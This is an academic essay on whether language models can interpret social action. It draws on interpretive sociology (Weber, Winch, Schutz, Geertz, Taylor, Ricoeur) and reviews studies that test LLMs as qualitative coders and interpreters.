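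Winch's remark is convincing about a table of word frequencies, but less so about a system that can sensibly continue almost any Chinese text. The small network trained on Othello moves kept track of the board because this helped it predict the next move, so learning probabilities can require learning what determines them. In Anna's case, Winch and Weber both seem partly right. The comparison between hands is statistical, but nobody would think of making it without knowing that a signal needs someone to see it.

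### Whose concepts does the researcher use?

Winch's main claim is that we must look at social relations from the inside. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, explain this by contrast with physics, where researchers do not ask particles what they think of their own behaviour. According to Winch, behaviour has meaning when it follows a rule that someone could also break or get wrong. If Anna's partner says "three hearts", it counts as a bid at the card table but not at the butcher's, because of rules that the people around him know how to apply. A researcher who doesn't know the rules can't say what happened, let alone explain it.

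Scholars dispute how far this extends. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch persuasive about understanding individual people, but much less so about society's institutions and regularities. Williamson (2009), in *Following a Rule*, finds the logic flawed and singles out Winch's aim of showing that meaningful behaviour must involve some kind of understanding or reflection. Weber also gives little support to a strong version of that claim, since he thought people mostly act from impulse or habit and are only vaguely aware of what their actions mean.

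The philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schutz (1954), in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*, explains how a researcher's concepts depend on those of the people studied. People have already sorted their world into friends, debts, insults and bids, and they act on this sorting, so the social scientist's concepts are "constructs of the second degree", built on the ones that people already use. Chemists can classify molecules however they find useful, because molecules have no concepts of their own. Witchcraft, for instance, was real to the inhabitants of seventeenth-century Salem, and a historian who leaves it out cannot explain what they did.

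Schutz also describes how to build a model of an action. The researcher observes a typical course of behaviour, then imagines an actor with only the goals and beliefs needed to produce it. Schutz calls this actor a puppet. An economist, for example, can place a puppet manufacturer in a free market and then in a cartel, and compare how much it produces in each. The model must be logically consistent and meet what Schutz calls the postulate of adequacy, which requires that a real person who acted as the model describes, and the people around them, would find the description understandable.

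This is a useful test of a language model's reading of an action. "Anna was letting her partner know that she held strong cards" passes because any card player would understand it. But it would pass even if it were false and Anna just had dust in her eye. *The Phenomenological Life-World Analysis and the Methodology of the Social Sciences* raises this problem for Schutz in general. He dropped Weber's causal requirement and kept only his requirement about meaning, so an economic model may count as adequate because people find it understandable, even if its assumptions are wildly unrealistic. This weakness matters more when the interpreter is very good at producing understandable text.

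### When all the evidence is more interpretation

A story that Geertz recorded in Morocco in 1968 shows how much interpreting an action can depend on the actors' concepts. In 1912, robbers took the goods of a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled him to *'ar*, compensation worth four or five times what he had lost, but the French, who were taking control of the area, had banned such pacts. Cohen, the sheikh who protected his trade and a company of armed men seized the flock of the robbers' tribe anyway. The tribesmen rode out to fight, but negotiated when they saw who had taken the flock. They agreed on 500 sheep, which Cohen picked out himself. When he drove them home, the French refused to believe his account of how he got them, jailed him as a spy for the rebels and took the sheep.

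An observer who knew nothing of *'ar* would have seen the taking of the sheep as theft. Cohen, the sheikh and the tribesmen saw it as a way of presenting a claim, and the French saw it as dealing with the enemy. Each party drew sensible conclusions from its own view of events.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* that how people see themselves and their relations to each other is part of their social practices. People cannot negotiate, for example, unless they see themselves as separate parties with their own interests. He contrasted this with traditional Japanese villages, where people reportedly valued unanimous decisions highly. A researcher who assumed that the villagers were bargaining could take every speech and concession as evidence of it, but only because of that mistaken assumption.

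Taylor concluded that we can defend a reading only by appealing to other readings, because no evidence is free of interpretation. If someone still doesn't understand, we can offer more readings, but no neutral procedure would force them to agree. He thought some people might have to change themselves before they could understand. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check a proof without anyone understanding it.

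Taylor's circle causes little difficulty in the case of Anna's wink. "Her partner bid low" is also an interpretation, but everyone at the table shares it, so it can still count against the claim that she was signalling strong cards. The circle becomes a problem when readers disagree about what would make sense. A language model trained mostly on texts from societies where bargaining is familiar might misread the village meeting in the same way as Taylor's researcher. Another model trained on the same texts would be a poor check on that reading, since it would probably give the same explanation.

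Geertz agrees that every level of an account involves interpretation, but he doesn't think coherence is enough to make a reading good. Nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story", he writes. He recommends guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses and drawing conclusions from the better ones, while staying close to what particular people said and did. His warning about coherence applies to language models, which can write a coherent account of almost anything.

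### Does the actor have the last word?

For Weber, the meaning of an action is the meaning it has for the people involved, and sociology does not look for an objectively "correct" meaning behind it. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur disagreed about how far the actor's intention settles what an action means. In *The Model of the Text* (1971), he argued that actions resemble writing. A text outlives the occasion of its writing, means things its author may not have had in mind, and is open to anyone who can read. Actions likewise leave marks on the world, have unplanned consequences, and acquire new meanings in later situations.

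If Anna's signal leads to a quarrel that breaks up the card club, the members may remember the signal as the moment when they stopped trusting each other. Anna did not intend this, but her saying so would not refute their reading. Ricoeur still thought that some readings were better than others. He thought that readers begin with guesses and then argue over which is most probable given the whole text or action.

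Geertz says he borrowed "and somewhat twisted" Ricoeur's idea of writing down action. The anthropologist's notes preserve what Ricoeur called the "said" of speaking, meaning the content people express rather than the passing event of speaking. By 1968, the sheikh was dead and the French captain had retired, but anyone could still study what they had "said" to one another over the sheep.

Ricoeur's account of meaning gives a text-only model more to work with than Weber's does. For Weber, Anna's intention fixes the meaning of her wink, so the model has to infer something that the notes may not contain. Ricoeur also finds meaning in what the wink did and how later readers can understand it, so more of the meaning may be in the notes. A historian of the card club can follow Ricoeur, but a researcher who wants to know whether Anna cheated still needs to find out what she intended.

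### What the interpreter has to bring

Weber holds that we can understand an action without having lived through anything like it, and quotes the remark that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". Putting oneself in the actor's place is a great help, he says, but not essential. We understand most clearly what we can grasp by reason alone, such as $2\times2=4$ or someone's choice of sensible means to an end. With anger, jealousy or ambition, it helps to be capable of the same feeling, though we can partly understand emotions stronger than any we could have. When people's ultimate values are very far from our own, we may have to accept them as facts and work out what follows from them.

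On this account, a text-only interpreter could interpret many actions. It needs no experience of card games to see why someone who wants to win might tell her partner what she holds. By the same reasoning, it should have more trouble with religious devotion or grief, where Weber thought imaginative participation helped most. But Weber was comparing people with other people. A historian who has never commanded an army has at least wanted something and been afraid of losing it, so we can't infer from Weber's remark about Caesar whether an interpreter could do without any such experience.

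Part of Schutz's account seems to favour the model. He says that everyday understanding has nothing to do with introspection, and that people learn it as they learn other things about the world. A jury uses rules of evidence to decide whether a killing was intentional, without reliving the killing. A reader can understand an editorial saying that France fears German rearmament without knowing its author or any French or German people. Most of what we know about others is also knowledge of types, such as postmen, whom we expect to deliver letters without knowing anything about their private hopes.

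A very large body of text can supply typical motives, since people have written so much about what card players, postmen and jealous husbands tend to want. But Schutz also traces our knowledge of other people to living among them. Because human beings are "born of mothers and not concocted in retorts", he writes, the experience of other people and the meaning of what they do comes before any other observation. The reader of the editorial already knows what it is for someone to be afraid. Schutz's editorial example is a good analogy for what a language model does if that knowledge can come through words, but if it has to come from meeting people, a model trained only on text lacks what Schutz thinks the rest of our understanding is built on. He didn't need to decide between these possibilities, because every reader he had in mind had both met people and learned about them through words.

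For Winch and Taylor, the interpreter must grasp a practice, but Winch's own work shows that this doesn't require being a member of it. When he wrote in 1964 about witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa, he relied on a book by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard rather than his own fieldwork. He evidently thought that a reader could learn enough about an unfamiliar practice from a text to correct the author's interpretation of it. He could do this partly because he took part in other practices, such as prayer and promising, with which he could compare it. A language model has descriptions of all these practices but takes part in them, if at all, only through words. Whether that is enough depends on whether using language counts as taking part, and Floridi and Gubelmann disagree about this.

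Geertz asks for less, since he says anthropologists want to be able to converse with natives, not to become or imitate them. He thinks that even finding one's feet in a strange place "never more than distantly succeeds". The obstacle is mostly "a lack of familiarity with the imaginative universe" in which other people's acts are signs. More evidence about the setting can reduce this unfamiliarity, and much of that evidence may be in writing.

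In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) agree with the methodologist Udo Kuckartz that the meaning of a text often depends on context that no one can infer from the text alone. They also cite his point that people who know more can recognise more levels of meaning. A language model may have more information about Moroccan trade pacts than most sociologists, but it has no information about the signal Anna and her partner agreed on in the car. Adding that fact to the prompt might improve the model's answer more than training it on another million books.

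Some of the missing context is hard to add because people take it for granted and don't think to write it down. Geertz notes that a finished study slips in most of the background readers need before it describes the event. Even the date and place of Cohen's story tell them a great deal. A researcher who spends months with people may notice what they take for granted only after getting it wrong. A model working from the notes can't make that mistake and see how people react.

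### When the action consists of words

Text can be an action as well as a record of one, because people act by speaking and writing when they promise, insult, apologise or give orders. Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, argues that sociology has mostly neglected this. Marx, Weber and Durkheim paid little attention to the details of speech and writing. Weber, for example, wrote at length about the commands, rules and files of bureaucracies, but not about their wording. Later sociologists such as Erving Goffman and Harold Garfinkel studied conversation closely, but in Castelle's view they mainly used it to learn about other things, such as how people maintain social order.

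Language was most neglected in computer models of society. Their simulated people could cooperate, trade or move to another neighbourhood, but Castelle writes that he has yet to see them speak. Researchers who analysed large collections of text used language to measure culture, but seldom asked what people were doing with their words.

Castelle thinks that language models expose this gap. His main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant started with a paragraph about who they were, and ChatGPT then generated everything they did in ordinary language. In the computer game *The Sims*, which inspired it, characters have numerical needs such as hunger and hygiene, and they choose among nearby objects to satisfy them. A language model instead chooses the next token from a list of about 100,000. For a remark of only ten tokens, this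 gives

$$(10^5)^{10}=10^{50}$$

possible sequences, although nearly all of them are nonsense. The simple games that economists use to study cooperation often give each player two options.

Smallville's inhabitants also differ from Schutz's puppets, which have only the motives that the researcher gives them. Each Smallville character starts with a one-paragraph description, and the language model supplies the rest from what it has learned about how people talk. This makes the simulation richer but harder to learn from, because nobody knows exactly which assumptions went into it.

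Such simulations show that a program can produce a good deal of recognisable social behaviour by generating text, which supports Castelle's complaint about models without language. But his suggestion that they may provide an "existence proof" that language is social action goes too far, because for Weber, social action needs an actor who attaches a meaning to it. Park and colleagues explicitly denied that their characters had genuine agency and compared them to animated Disney characters. Castelle himself leaves open whether Smallville deserves to be called language as social action. He mentions that the sociologist Andrew Abbott sees actors as by-products of repeated actions, so that one need not begin with an agent. This avoids the problem, but it uses "social action" in a different sense from Weber's.

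The charge of neglect is fairer, though it applies more to what sociologists studied than to how they defined their subject. Weber's definition covers speech. He lists spoken statements among the things we can understand directly, and the cyclists' insults were one of his examples of social action.

If speaking is acting, a transcript of a meeting contains part of the action. When someone closes the meeting by saying "The meeting is closed", the transcript includes the words she used to close it. A reader can also see what she was replying to, whether she was polite, and whether anyone objected. In Anna's case, the notes contain only somebody's description of the wink.

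The transcript doesn't contain what enabled those words to close the meeting. They close it when the chairperson says them, but people would laugh if a visitor did. The minutes may show that the chairperson was elected, but her authority consists in the others' readiness to treat the meeting as closed when she says so. Weber similarly describes even the state as existing only while people are likely to act accordingly. The transcript also leaves out her tone, what she hoped to prevent by closing the meeting early, and whether people actually stopped and went home.

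It will usually omit silences too, although Schutz points out that refusing to sell at a given price is as much an economic action as selling. Once Anna and her partner have agreed on their signal, she tells him that her cards are weak by *not* winking during a hand, so notes that list only her winks leave out most of what she told him.

How much is missing from a written record therefore depends on the kind of action. Players at a card table can see each other's faces and remember earlier evenings, and very little of this gets into notes on the game. Strangers arguing on an internet forum have little except the text, so someone who reads the whole thread later has nearly all the information they had, apart from private messages and their beliefs about who else was reading.

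## How well do models interpret social action when tested?

Most tests of language models as interpreters test coding, in which a researcher labels passages of interviews, field notes or articles by what they express. Coding is the easiest part of interpretive research to score, because researchers can count how often two coders give the same passage the same label. Tests in which a model must interpret a passage without a list of labels are rarer and much harder to score. Developers have since replaced nearly all the models tested, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would score.

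### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people read 100 field notes about winks, and each labels 18 of the winks as signals. If they picked their 18 at random, they would both say "signal" about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18) and both say "not a signal" about 67% of the time (0.82 × 0.82). They would agree on about 70 notes without having read any of them. If they actually agree on 85, the usual correction, called Cohen's kappa, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

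$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.70}{1-0.70}=0.5$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, researchers call anything above about 0.6 "substantial".

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every passage gets the same label. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers for evidence of four ideas. On one of them, how two quantities change together, the model gave the same score as human experts in 93% of interviews, but kappa was only 0.20. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each interview and took the majority answer, agreement rose to 97% and kappa to 0.49. That rise in agreement amounts to about two of the 60 interviews,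 so a few changed scores can also move kappa a lot.

Even a high kappa shows only that two coders agree, and they may share a mistake. If the notes support reading Anna's wink as either a signal or a bluff, a model that says "bluff" still scores lower when the human coder says "signal".

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested how much this matters. Three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI service. They had 72 labels for how the teachers were using it, and some of these required guessing at an intention that the teacher hadn't stated. Since a message could get several labels, the researchers measured the overlap between two coders' sets:

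$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one coder picks "feedback" and "grading" and another picks "feedback" and "lesson planning", they share one label out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. On average, the human coders overlapped with each other by 0.52, and the models overlapped with the human coders by 0.30.

The models had done considerably worse by the usual standard. But the researchers also showed pairs of label sets to an education expert who didn't know who or what had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred each kind about equally often (51.5% against 48.5%). A ranking based on all the comparisons put two of the models above two of the three people. For several labels, the expert sided with the models even though the human coders agreed with each other.

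A single expert's preferences don't establish which labels are correct either, and an expert who couldn't tell good labels from bad ones would also have produced an even split. Still, the result weakens the inference from low agreement to bad interpretation, which most of the other tests rely on.

### Applying somebody else's labels

Dunivin (2024) reported an early and optimistic result in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*. The task, which Dunivin called "hermeneutic", was to label how passages from the *New York Times* portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. Dunivin adjusted the label definitions on one set of passages and then tested GPT-4 on 111 others. The average kappa over nine labels was 0.68 when the model had to justify each decision and 0.59 when it didn't. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, scored only 0.34 even with justifications.

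The average conceals large differences between labels:

| What the label records | GPT-4's kappa |
|---|---|
| Something lasting is named after Du Bois | 1.00 |
| Du Bois was politically or socially active | 0.81 |
| An academic organisation engages with his legacy | 0.63 |
| Du Bois was a scholar or intellectual | 0.61 |
| An activist organisation engages with his legacy | 0.30 |

A building's name is there in the words, whereas it can take some thought to work out who is speaking for a movement. (The last label applied to only 11 passages, so its score is not very reliable.)

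GPT-4 also kept misreading one label, "Academic Repute". Dunivin meant Du Bois's reputation *among* academics, but the model took it to mean his reputation *as* an academic. Repeatedly rewording the definition didn't help, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did. The human coders had no trouble with the original title. Dunivin points out that coders also learn what labels mean by developing and discussing them, while the model has only the written description. In Durt's terms, Dunivin had to turn context into co-text, here by writing the intended meaning into the title.

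Tang and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions matters. When the model reasoned step by step, kappa was 0.36 with their first instructions and 0.60 after they refined them. Even then, the model got all four scores right in only 47% of the interviews.

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, set a harder task. In January 2026 they reported how seven models, from very small ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, had labelled 121 features of rituals in 567 texts about 73 cultures. The features included whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced, and how much psychological discomfort it involved. Because most features are absent from most rituals, a model could do well on raw agreement by always answering "absent". The researchers therefore used a score called F1:

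$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of a model's "present" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of present features that the model identifies. Suppose 10 rituals involve fasting, and a model reports fasting in 20, including 6 of those 10. Then $P$ is 0.3, $R$ is 0.6 and $F_1$ is 0.4. On the main set of 115 features, the best model scored 0.41.

The better models scored above 0.6 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually state outright. Scores were below 0.3 for psychological discomfort and emotional arousal, which a reader often has to infer. This is a serious weakness for anyone interested in what an action meant to its participants.

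People found some of the features difficult too. Two human coders labelled six further features, all about doing things in unison. Their raw agreement was 89%, but their average kappa was 0.57, ranging from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for general movement. The models tended to do better on features where people agreed more. Human coders mostly erred by missing features, whereas most of the models erred by reporting features that weren't there.

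The study probably understates what these models could do. They received short definitions without worked examples and had to reply with only a number, although Dunivin had found that asking for a justification helps. For nearly all the features in the main set, the models were scored against one expert's judgement, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have done. The task was also the reverse of Geertz's, because the coder had to reduce an ethnographer's thick description to a one or a zero.

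*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports a more favourable result by Hill and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with human analysts in analysing focus groups about healthcare. The models did no worse than people at applying ready-made labels, but their results varied more when they had to develop categories themselves and interpret tone and context.

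### When a few labels decide the result

Researchers usually count labels to answer a broader question, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Suppose human coders label 60 of 200 Conservative sentences and 40 of 200 Labour sentences as right-wing. If the parties didn't really differ, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so a researcher would normally report a difference. Suppose a model then misses ten of those Conservative sentences and adds five Labour ones, making the counts 50 and 45. The model agrees with the human coders on 385 of 400 sentences, or 96%, but a gap of five would occur by chance more than half the time, so a researcher using the model's labels would normally not report a difference.

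Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts with several versions of the prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels. The best models, from the generation of GPT-4o, led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. These figures average two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and one for those where they didn't. The models' labels more often missed a difference than produced a false one. The risk was about 5% for detecting humour, but for some models it exceeded 65% when the labels concerned political ideology or how a text framed an issue.

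A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where they did show a difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. Some false findings are to be expected when 18 models and at least five prompts per task give a researcher 90 or more combinations to try, but readers of the finished paper would see only the combination that worked.

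Careful prompting did little to solve the problem. Prompt choice explained less than 1% of the variation in errors, while features of the task explained 21%. Rewording a prompt can change a borderline result, but no style of prompt reliably prevented mistakes. The choice of model also matters outside statistics. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites a comparison by Wen and colleagues in which GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini differed substantially in the stability of the themes they found.

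Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, and to justify this they removed the texts that human coders had disagreed on. Their figures therefore describe the clearer cases. Two teams of human coders might also reach different conclusions from the same texts, but this design can't show how often they would.

### From labels to readings

Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, distinguish four levels of meaning in qualitative research. Applied to Anna's card game, they might look like this:

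| Level | What an analysis might say about the game |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | Anna winked just before her partner bid |
| Categorical | The wink is one of several wordless exchanges between partners |
| Interpretive | Anna was letting her partner know that she held strong cards |
| Theoretical | A secret code sets the partners apart from the rest of the table, as some theory of groups predicts |

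Pi and colleagues used these levels to sort 300 papers. People did the analysis in 231 of them, and the other 69 presented systems that automated a major part of it. The human studies were mostly interpretive or theoretical, while the automated systems were mostly descriptive or categorical and only occasionally interpretive. This is only indirect evidence of what the models could do, because engineers may have chosen to build systems for tasks that are easy to score. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to assign levels to the human papers, it matched their judgement 85% of the time, but this is another labelling task.

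Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, tested summaries instead. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro, both older models, sets of survey comments about work and asked for three themes with a short explanation of each. Human researchers summarized the comments in the same way. Perez and colleagues then listed the concepts in each summary and counted how many were right, how many were invented and how many were missing. In their worked example, a summary with three right concepts, one missing and one invented scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

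| Number of comments | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nova Pro | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 800 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

On the set of 100 comments, Claude's summary scored higher than the human one on automatic measures of similarity to the original text. But it scored 0.35 on concepts, so similar wording is a bad substitute for checking meaning.

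The gap between people and models is harder to interpret because Perez and colleagues scored summaries against a human analysis, which gives human summaries an advantage. A model that picked three other themes, equally well supported by the comments, would lose points for each concept it left out and each one it added. In their worked example, the score is the same as the overlap measure that Liu and colleagues used. In Liu and colleagues' study, a blinded expert judged people and models to be about equally good, even though their labels overlapped little. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their standard reflects one human interpretive framework, and that two models and a single survey question can't settle the matter.

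### Good evening, ladies and gentlemen

In *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?* (2025), Dörpinghaus and Tiemann tested four models on Schiller's poem "Ode to Joy", a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, part of Kant's essay on enlightenment, and the greeting "Guten Abend, meine Damen und Herren" ("Good evening, ladies and gentlemen"). They asked each model ten times to divide each text into units of meaning and identify the actors. Qwen 2.5 divided the German poem into between 7 and 83 sections. ChatGPT-4 was much more consistent on the poem, but it typically divided the Bible passage into 21 sections in German and 10 in English.

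The greeting is short enough that the answers can be compared with a human reading. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann describe what a reader should find using objective hermeneutics, the sociologist Ulrich Oevermann's method of reconstructing a situation from the words spoken in it. One person is speaking to more than one listener in the evening, possibly in a theatre, a lecture room or a television studio. The sentence has at least two parts, one about the time and one addressing the audience.

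| Reader | Actors (middle value, range) | Parts (middle value, range) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading | A speaker and several listeners | At least 2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 2 (1–2) | 1 (always) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 (0–3) | 1 (1–2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (always) | 1 (always) |

Two actors (the speaker and the audience) and three actors (the speaker, the ladies and the gentlemen) both fit the human reading. Zero is defensible if "actor" means someone the text names, but four is hard to explain. The models mostly treated the greeting as a single unit, so they missed the division the human reader makes. We can't tell from the numbers whether any model would have thought of a television studio, which is the more interesting part of the reading.

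Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that the four models apply no coherent method of interpretation. The variation between runs of the same model suggests that the models used no stable definition of a "section". The two researchers also expected different models to give similar answers if the models could interpret, but two good critics may divide a poem quite differently. The test measured consistency in preparing a text for interpretation and did not assess the quality of a reading.

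Researchers in the German tradition of reconstructive social research, who work through transcripts line by line to find out what people take for granted as well as what they say, have asked models for full interpretations. In *Distributed interpretation*, Schäffer and Lieder (2022) used GPT-3 and the Luminous models of the German company Aleph Alpha to apply one such approach, the documentary method. They explain that telling a model to use the method would not be enough, so they put three worked examples in the prompt. Each contained an interview excerpt, a "formulating" interpretation, which restates what the speaker says, and a "reflecting" one, which works out the outlook behind how the speaker says it. The model then had to follow the same pattern for a new excerpt. They revised the prompt until the model produced an interpretation they considered viable.

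This procedure can show that a model is able to produce a passable reading, but not how often it would do so on new transcripts. Lieder and Schäffer later developed the method with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Mistral. *Reconstructive Social Research Prompting* describes modular prompts and an exchange in which researchers and models refine an interpretation together. They argue that this can make analysis significantly deeper and more efficient. However, if a researcher has corrected a reading several times, its quality reflects the work of both the researcher and the model. Finding out what the model contributed would require comparing the result with what the same researcher produces alone or with a colleague.

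Schäffer and Lieder also point out that human interpreters usually can't say how they arrived at a reading, although they can justify it afterwards. Beginners learn the skill in workshops by watching and imitating experienced interpreters. Three examples in a prompt give a model a much more limited form of this training.

Historians who work alone often have no such group. Möbus (2026), in *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz lebensgeschichtliche Interviews interpretieren*, tried to create one from models, using a ten-minute passage from a life-history interview recorded in 1981. The speaker, Frau A., was born in 1925 in the Sauerland, in western Germany, and begins by saying that she was the first grandchild and for a long time the only one. The models interpreted the passage and then discussed it in the roles of researchers from different schools. Möbus began with GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3, and eventually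 got convincing results from small models running on a local computer, which keeps interviews private. At a conference, people read the models' discussion aloud and researchers then debated it.

Möbus checked the readings by judgement, without scores, and presents the work as a workshop report. Whether such a discussion can replace a group depends partly on whether its members bring different knowledge. One model playing several roles draws on the same training each time. Using several models may help more than expected, since the models Goodall and colleagues tested agreed with each other much less (an average kappa of 0.23) than the human coders did (0.57). But disagreement is useful only if some of the readings are good, and part of the disagreement in that study came from very weak models, one of which answered "present" almost every time.

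### When the model is also the interviewee

Some companies and researchers have proposed interviewing models in place of people, so that the model supplies both the action and the words for interpreting it. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 qualitative researchers try this with GPT-4-turbo. Each brought the transcript of a real interview, described a person for the model to play, and asked it questions from the original study.

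Many of the researchers were impressed at first. One who studied older people recognised the model's complaint that care home residents have little say over their daily routines. After several questions, the differences between the model's answers and those of real interviewees became clearer. The model's answers averaged about 360 words but read like summaries of an interview. "You can have detail without depth," one researcher said. Real ride-share drivers had told another researcher about a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, and people often wandered onto subjects that turned out to matter, whereas the model stuck to the question. It also explained its opinions by citing its assigned identity ("Being non-binary and Black..."), which people seldom do as directly.

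A researcher whom the paper calls Cameron compared a model's accounts of two characters. One was a low-income 18-year-old Latina from southeast Texas, about to become the first in her family to attend university, and the other was described only as someone admitted to an elite university. The model gave the second character an early start, plenty of resources and a supportive family, with deadlines as the main difficulty. For the first, it focused on what her community lacked. Cameron's real interviewees had been challenging the assumptions about merit that the second character took for granted, so the model had supplied the conventional story her research was meant to examine.

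The researchers may have been more critical because they knew they were talking to a machine. A blind comparison of transcripts would be better evidence of how lifelike the answers were, and a newer model might well do better. But however good the answers are, a simulated interview has no real person behind it. The first character, the applicant from Texas, doesn't exist, so a reading of that character can't be wrong about a real person in the way a reading of Frau A.'s childhood can. The answers could still be accurate about applicants of that kind, but checking this would require interviewing some of them.

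### Checking a reading against the actor

The tests support using models to apply well-defined labels when the passage states what the label requires, provided someone checks a sample. Models have done worse at inferring feelings, and their labels can be too inaccurate for a study that depends on small differences. The evidence on open interpretation is mainly demonstrations and scores that penalise any departure from one human reading.

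All of these studies compared a model's reading with that of another reader, whether a coder, an expert or the researcher who ran the test. None compared it with what the person who acted says they meant. Taylor would say that readings can only rest on other readings, but researchers can often get better evidence than a stranger's opinion. For example, Liu and colleagues' labels concerned what teachers were trying to do, and researchers could ask some of those teachers.

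Weber wanted researchers to compare an interpretation with the course of events, and they could test models in the same way. Researchers could record a series of card games and write notes on them, but hold back the players' cards and later explanations. Current models and experienced card players would then read the same notes and estimate how probable each explanation of a wink was. If only the models did badly, the fault would lie with them. If the card players did badly too, the notes probably left out too much. The researchers could then reveal that Anna's partner had bid low, and see which readers changed their minds and whether they moved closer to the truth. Some of the notes should contain too little evidence to tell a signal from a bluff, because a good interpreter also has to recognise such cases.

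## Should interpretive research use language models?

Some people would object to letting a language model interpret interviews even if its test results were excellent. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries, opposes using such systems in "reflexive" research. In this kind of research, researchers examine how their own background and assumptions shape what they see, and treat this as part of the analysis. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the paper, developed one of the main reflexive methods, reflexive thematic analysis.

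### What the signatories reject

In this method, a theme is more than a topic. *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) gives an example from Braun and Clarke. Anyone could write down the topic "good experiences in healthcare" before reading a single interview. "Validation of my personhood" is a theme in their sense because it connects what patients say about quite different things, and a researcher has to build it from the interviews. Braun and Clarke hold that researchers create themes rather than discover them, so coding can't be accurate or inaccurate. Most tests of language models as coders measured how well the models agreed with another coder, and by this standard those scores mean little, whether high or low.

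*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research* (2026) summarises the signatories' three reasons. They hold that generative AI produces text from statistics, so it can't make meaning or reflect on itself. They see qualitative research as a practice in which people study people. They also object to the harm that big AI companies do to the environment and to workers in the Global South. The signatories describe this last point as more ethical than methodological, but Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes them as calling all three "interconnected". They conclude that using AI is "inappropriate in all phases", even for a first round of labels, a position that De Paoli (2025) quotes and attacks in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis*.

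Nguyen and Welch make a similar case about qualitative analysis in general in a 2025 article subtitled *Analyzing—Or Just Chatting?* They call the interpretation of meaning "an inherently human capability". They argue that the limits of present tools come from the transformer design, and that no larger model, better prompt or technical improvement can remove them. That is a prediction about every future model of this design, and Bender and Koller's similar prediction about arithmetic failed within the year. Nguyen and Welch's more practical complaint is that when a model does badly, its defenders recommend a better prompt, and so blame the user for a weakness in the technology. Glessmer (2025) quotes this complaint with approval in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*.

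### From "no understanding" to "no use"

Much of the case against using the models comes down to this argument:

1. A language model doesn't understand the texts it works on.
2. So its output can't be an interpretation.
3. So researchers shouldn't use it.

Even if Floridi is right that the models understand nothing, their output can still be an interpretation. The act of interpreting requires grasping the meaning, but a text such as the sentence about Anna's strong cards can count as an interpretation even if whatever produced it didn't grasp the meaning.

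Jowsey and colleagues have a good reason to insist that researchers using reflexive thematic analysis do the interpreting themselves. If the method is for a particular researcher to work out what the interviews mean to her, then someone who hands that work to a language model isn't using the method. But this reason applies only to methods defined in this way. A sociologist who just wants to know whether Anna was signalling may not care how anyone arrived at the answer.

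Even if a language model's output isn't an interpretation in any sense, it doesn't follow that researchers shouldn't use it, since they already use dictionaries and the search function in a word processor. That conclusion would follow only if nobody who understands the material judged the output before it shaped the findings. A researcher who reads a suggestion, goes back to the interview and decides that the suggestion is wrong is doing the interpreting herself.

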